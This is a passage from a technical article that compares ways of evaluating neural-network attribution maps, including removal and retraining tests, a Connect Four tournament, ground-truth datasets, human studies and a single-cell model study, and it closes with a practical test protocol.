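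Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy, so they recommend testing several levels of removal. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This is plausible, but the fall directly shows only that the new networks couldn't get the same information from the remaining pixels.

The shape of the mask also affects the result. When a map scatters its top scores over the image, a new network can infer the missing pixels from their neighbours, whereas a solid patch removes those neighbours too. The two successful ways of combining noisy maps tended to remove whole objects, which may explain much of their lead.

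Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this more directly. They processed maps without using the model or the data, for example by smoothing them. Such processing can't add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They traced the effect to a bias in ROAR toward blurry masks and found the same pattern in ROAD, a related benchmark. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* gives a practical example, in which its own method scored slightly below Grad-CAM until a smoothing step made the two similar.

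So a map with a bad ROAR score may still be right about the original network, and a map may score well because it is smooth. Comparing maps at the same resolution, for example by adding up each map's values within fixed patches, removes some of the advantage smooth maps have.

### Restoring inputs instead of removing them

Macdonald and colleagues ran the removal test in reverse. They started with random pixels, put back the original ones in order of relevance, and measured how quickly the network's score returned to its original value. Their error measure, distortion, is half the average squared difference from the original score.

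Suppose each input of the example network is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability when it is unknown. These are the distortions at (1, 2):

| Inputs restored | Distortion |
|---|---|
| None | 2.39 |
| x₁ | 0.33 |
| x₂ | 3.00 |
| Both | 0 |

Restoring x₁ first removes most of the error, but restoring x₂ first, which is the order the z-plus map gives, makes the error larger than restoring nothing.

Macdonald and colleagues compared LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, the gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, SHAP, LIME and Rate-Distortion Explanation (RDE), a new method that searches for a map with low distortion and few marked pixels. They used 50 handwritten digits from MNIST, with 512 random fillings per image, and 50 colour photographs from STL-10, with 64 random fillings per image.

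On MNIST, distortion fell fastest with RDE. On STL-10, RDE had the lowest distortion when only a few pixels were restored, but not throughout, as expected for a method that searches for small sets of pixels. RDE also had an advantage because it optimised almost exactly what the test measures, with the same kind of random filling, while the other methods did not optimise this objective.

Wäldchen and colleagues later pointed out a more serious problem with this approach. They examined maps from a 2021 follow-up that used stronger optimisation methods to find a small set of pixels that kept a photograph classified as "bird". All four optimisers selected pixels whose outline formed a bird's head that was not in the photograph. The ordinary gradient map showed no such head.

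This can happen because the random filling doesn't depend on which pixels the map keeps. If the map keeps a head-shaped patch of black pixels and fills the rest with random colours, the patch stands out and the network detects a head. A realistic filling would continue the black area, so the network would no longer detect a head. The maps therefore scored well by creating evidence, which means that a map with a higher score on such a test can be a worse explanation.

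### The Connect Four tournament

Wäldchen and colleagues avoided unrealistic fillings by training a network to handle missing information from the start. They used the game Connect Four, in which two players drop coloured pieces into a grid of six rows and seven columns, and the first to get four in a row wins.

The network receives three grids of zeros and ones, one for each player's pieces and one for the empty fields. The program hides a piece's colour by setting that piece's entry in the player grids to zero. The grid of empty fields still shows that the field is occupied, so the network can make legal moves. During training, the network played against itself while the program hid a random share of the colours on each turn, up to a fixed limit.

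With a limit of 50%, the agent played well, though not as well as one trained on full information. It won 66% of its games against a search program that simulated 1,000 games per move, compared with 93.6% for the fully informed agent. Both agents predicted 39 of the 41 moves in a game between perfect players. The agent generally played worse as more colours were hidden at random, so showing it the right colours should help.

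In the tournament, two copies of this agent played each other, each paired with a different explanation method. A turn worked as follows:

1. The agent looked at the full board, and the method explained its most probable move.
2. For each piece, the program added up the absolute scores in the two colour grids.
3. It revealed the colours of the half of the pieces with the highest totals and hid the rest.
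4. The agent chose its actual move from this partial board, picking at random according to its move probabilities.

Each pair of methods played 1,000 games, and a draw counted as half a win. DeepSHAP, guided backpropagation and an optimisation method similar to RDE tied for the best results. The gradient, LRP with the epsilon rule and deep Taylor decomposition formed a second group, and SmoothGrad came last. The ranking was similar when each method chose colours for an agent playing against a fully informed copy of itself. With 1,000 games, chance can shift a win rate by about three percentage points in either direction, so it could explain small differences within a group.

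Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad did badly because the noisy boards it averages over are not valid positions. The tie for first place is more surprising, because the optimisation method searches directly for pieces that lead the agent to the right move, while DeepSHAP and guided backpropagation do not.

Guided backpropagation's success is consistent with its failure when the last layers are random, because a map can reveal useful pieces even if it would look much the same for another move. Three pieces in a row matter for almost any sensible move, either to complete the line or to block it.

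### Finding the winning pieces

In a second experiment, which had a more definite answer, Wäldchen and colleagues collected 500 positions in which the agent assigned at least 90% probability to a winning move. The obvious reason for such a move is the three pieces it would complete into a line of four, so the researchers counted how many of those pieces were among each method's three highest-ranked.

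They estimated Shapley values by sampling only boards with at least a chosen share of the colours visible. The best version kept at least half the colours visible and found two or more of the winning pieces in at least 75% of the positions. DeepSHAP, guided backpropagation, the gradient and LRP all did much better than the sampled Shapley values, although none has a comparable theoretical justification.

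Wäldchen and colleagues' explanation is that training didn't control the agent's behaviour well enough when most colours were hidden. There may be no sensible move to learn from such a board, and the training did too little to make the agent spread its probabilities evenly. Shapley values average over the agent's outputs on these boards, many of which were essentially random. Wäldchen and colleagues propose training the agent to estimate the value of moves, or adding an "I don't know" option for classifiers.

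This explains the poor results when the sampling included nearly empty boards. It explains the results of the best version less fully, because that version left those boards out. Shapley values also measure something slightly different from the test, since a piece outside the winning line can still affect the probability of the move.

The optimisation method did worse than Shapley sampling here, despite tying for first place in the tournament. It often selected pieces that suggested the right move for a reason other than the agent's. A strong tournament result therefore shows that the revealed pieces are useful for choosing the move, but not that the agent chose it because of them.

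Results from one game can't establish which method is best for photographs or text. The input has only 42 fields, and neighbouring pieces are much harder to predict from each other than neighbouring pixels. The tournament used one trained agent, revealed half the colours in every position, and tested one version of LRP. Taking the absolute values of the scores also removed the distinction between evidence for and against a move.

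Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) applied the same training idea on a much larger scale in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to reconstruct text in which a varying share of the tokens were masked. A user can then remove a token by masking it, which produces the kind of input the model was often trained on. The training also penalises confident wrong guesses when little text is visible, so the model should be less prone to the random behaviour of the Connect Four agent. On standard benchmarks it came within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This approach doesn't help people who need to explain an existing model.

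### Images and texts with known answers

Researchers can also build a task in which they know where the evidence is. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* does this with computer-generated scenes of simple objects. A network answers questions such as what colour a certain cube is, and a mask marks the pixels of the relevant objects. The dataset has 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones.

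It scores each map in two ways. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that falls inside the mask. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K top-ranked pixels that fall inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. Suppose the mask covers 100 pixels. If 60% of the relevance and 80 of the 100 top-ranked pixels fall inside it, the two scores are 0.6 and 0.8. A few pixels with very high relevance outside the mask can lower mass accuracy a lot while barely affecting rank accuracy, so the two measures can rank methods differently.

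The comparison of ten methods contradicted some conclusions from earlier studies. Neither measure requires changing the image, so off-distribution inputs are not a problem. But both assume the network uses the pixels it should. If it uses a shortcut, such as a shadow next to the cube, an accurate map gets a low score.

*Evaluating Neural Network Explanation Methods using Hybrid Documents and Morphosyntactic Agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) proposes two tests for text. In the first, sentences from different documents are shuffled and joined in groups of ten. A network classifies the mixture, for instance as a post about electronics, and the test checks whether the top-ranked word came from a document of that class. In the second, a network reads the start of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb will be singular or plural. In "the man with the telescope", the top-ranked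 word should be "man", not "telescope".

These are the shares of correct answers for an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time:

| Method | Mixed reviews | Mixed newsgroup posts | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| LIMSSE, a version of LIME | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
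| Gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

LRP and DeepLIFT were the most consistent across tasks and five types of network. LIMSSE runs the network on short pieces of the text, which worked well for finding a topic but often separated a verb from its subject. For the LSTM, always choosing the last word before the verb would have scored 0.66, almost as well. The size of the gradient did badly here too, because it has no sign.

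The review test is less informative than it looks from the numbers. There were only two classes, positive and negative, and a random word already came from the right kind of review 70% of the time. The test used DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, and both that rule and LRP treated the LSTM's gates as fixed weights. The results don't automatically apply to transformers, although AttnLRP later did well in similar tests.

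Poerner and colleagues also compared the maps with words that people had marked as relevant. In one post about electronics, the top-ranked word in the LRP map was the surname "Kolstad", which no one had marked. The name appeared 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in electronics posts, so the network had probably learned to use it as a clue. Under this comparison the word counted as an error, although an explanation method should reveal such clues.

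### Whether maps help people

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, tested what 488 people could do with the explanations. The networks classified product reviews as positive or negative, and scientific abstracts as computer science, mathematics or physics.

In one task, participants saw the three top-ranked words or phrases from a confident prediction and guessed the network's answer. In another, the network was unsure, and participants used its evidence for and against each class to guess the correct answer. They gained 1 point for a confident correct guess and 0.5 for an unsure one, and lost the same amounts for wrong guesses.

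| Method | Network's answer, reviews | Network's answer, abstracts | Correct answer, reviews | Correct answer, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, words | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP, phrases | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| LRP, words | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Random phrases | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

LIME was clearly best for conveying the network's answer. LRP and DeepLIFT gave acceptable evidence only when the network was right. On the abstracts, single words from either method were less useful than random phrases, so it is better to show the top-ranked words with some of their context.

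LRP phrases did best when participants had to classify abstracts the network was uncertain about. In one case the network wrongly leaned towards physics, and LRP's evidence for physics included the phrase "derive policy gradients". A participant recognised the phrase as computer science, so they found the evidence for physics unconvincing and confidently gave the correct answer.

A third task tested whether people could tell a good network from a poor one by comparing their explanations. On the reviews, no method clearly beat random words. On the abstracts, phrases from LRP and DeepLIFT helped somewhat when both networks had given the right answer. Participants also tended to prefer explanations with more highlighted text.

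These scores measure usefulness, which depends only partly on faithfulness. If a network relies on a surname, a faithful map will show the surname, but a person who sees it probably won't guess the topic.

### The 2026 single-cell study

Biologists use large models that predict a cell's type from the activity of thousands of its genes. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, used LRP to find which genes these predictions depend on. To choose a method, they first ran a removal test on three models, scored by the area between two removal curves, as in the AttnLRP tests.

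| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma 2) | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, constant attention | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP, AttnLRP's attention rule | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random ranking | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

LRP came first on all three models, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same measure to select the combination of LRP rules for each model. They chose AttnLRP's attention rule for two models and constant attention for the third, in each case the option that scored better. This let them tune LRP to the test. They describe no similar tuning for integrated gradients, although its results depend on the reference input.

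LRP beat every other method in each column even with the worse of the two attention rules, so the choice between them did not decide the ranking. On the Pythia model, though, the worse rule reduces LRP's lead over integrated gradients from 0.123 to 0.038. Some other rules also differed between the models; the epsilon rule, for example, was used only for the two Cell2Sentence models. The comparison doesn't include scores for the rejected combinations. The results are good evidence for LRP on Gemma 2 and scGPT, where its lead is large, but they hardly separate it from integrated gradients on Pythia. Selecting the rules on one set of cells and comparing the methods on another would have been fairer.

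In the same study, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tested whether LRP could recover known connections between simulated genes. A simulator generated cells with 128 genes, each regulated by ten others, and a model learned to predict the effect of switching one gene up or down. Relevance traced back to the perturbed gene's normal activity identified direct connections slightly but significantly better than chance. It did not recover whether a connection raised or lowered the other gene's activity.

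This weak result may be due to the model, whose predictions were only moderately accurate and which may never have learned the connections. To test the map separately, the researchers removed the model's information about which gene had been perturbed. The correlation between the predicted and actual responses fell from 0.506 to 0.035, and the relevance of that information agreed well with the resulting changes, with a rank correlation of 0.814. The map was therefore fairly faithful to a model that had only partly learned the biology.

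In a version of the task with only a few known connections, the result also depended on the choice of control. LRP clearly beat randomly chosen target genes, but it did not significantly beat randomly rewired networks in which every gene kept its original number of connections. LRP gave high scores to the genes that responded most strongly to each perturbation, but its scores did not distinguish which of those genes the perturbed gene regulated directly.

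### Why the rankings conflict

Guided backpropagation did worse than random in ROAR but tied for first place in Connect Four. DeepSHAP also tied for first place in Connect Four but did poorly in the CIFAR-10 retraining test. LRP led in the first removal tests, was in the second group in Connect Four, and lost to LIME when people had to guess a network's answer.

Most of these results are compatible because the tests measure different things. For example, a piece can help an agent choose a move even though a retrained network could do without it, and a word can be the real reason for a prediction without being useful to a person.

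Even two removal tests can rank the same inputs differently. In the example network, suppose we remove an input by setting it to 1 instead of 0. Removing x₁ then changes nothing, because x₁ is already 1, while removing x₂ still raises the output by 1. If the test measures the size of the change in either direction, x₂ is now the more important input. By this test, the z-plus map, which came last before, orders the inputs correctly and the gradient does not.

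Studies also use the same name for different versions of a method. "LRP" meant the alpha-beta and epsilon rules in the 2015 removal test, the epsilon rule alone in Connect Four, and rules chosen for each model in the single-cell study. Switching from signed to absolute scores, or from pixels to patches, can also change the ranking. A result therefore applies to the version of the method, the model and the definition of removal used in the test.

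### A test protocol

For a new model, it is better to run a small test on the model itself than to rely on a published ranking. The following order keeps the cost low and avoids most of the problems above:

1. **Write down the question first.** Choose the output to explain, such as one logit or the difference between two, and decide whether the map should find inputs that change the output when removed or inputs that are enough to preserve it.
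2. **Choose at least two replacements for missing inputs.** For photographs, these could be a blurred copy and patches from other images. If the model's training included masked inputs, use its mask.
3. **Set aside separate inputs for tuning.** Select rules, references and the treatment of signs on these, with the same effort for every method, and then leave the settings alone.
4. **Include simple controls.** A random ranking shows how much damage removal does by itself. An edge detector, or the size of each input value, shows how well a ranking can do without the model. Smooth all the maps equally, or add up their scores over the same patches.
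5. **Remove inputs in both directions.** Start with the highest-ranked inputs in one run and the lowest-ranked in another, and keep the whole curves. For a sample of inputs, also compare each score with the effect of removing that input alone, including its sign.
6. **Compare methods on the same inputs.** If the difference between two methods varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.2, its average over 50 images has a standard error of about 0.03. With 400 images, this falls to 0.01.
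7. **Plant a clue.** Train a copy of the model on data where, for example, a small mark determines the class. Confirm that removing the mark changes the prediction, and only then check whether the map finds it.

With 100 removal steps at 5 ms each, testing one ranking takes half a second per image, so testing five methods in both directions with two replacements on 400 images takes a little over an hour. Retraining takes far more compute and is worthwhile mainly when the question is about the data. If the order of the methods changes with the replacement, the test doesn't establish which method is best, and the user should report both results. If no method beats the controls, the user should not use the maps to explain that model's predictions.
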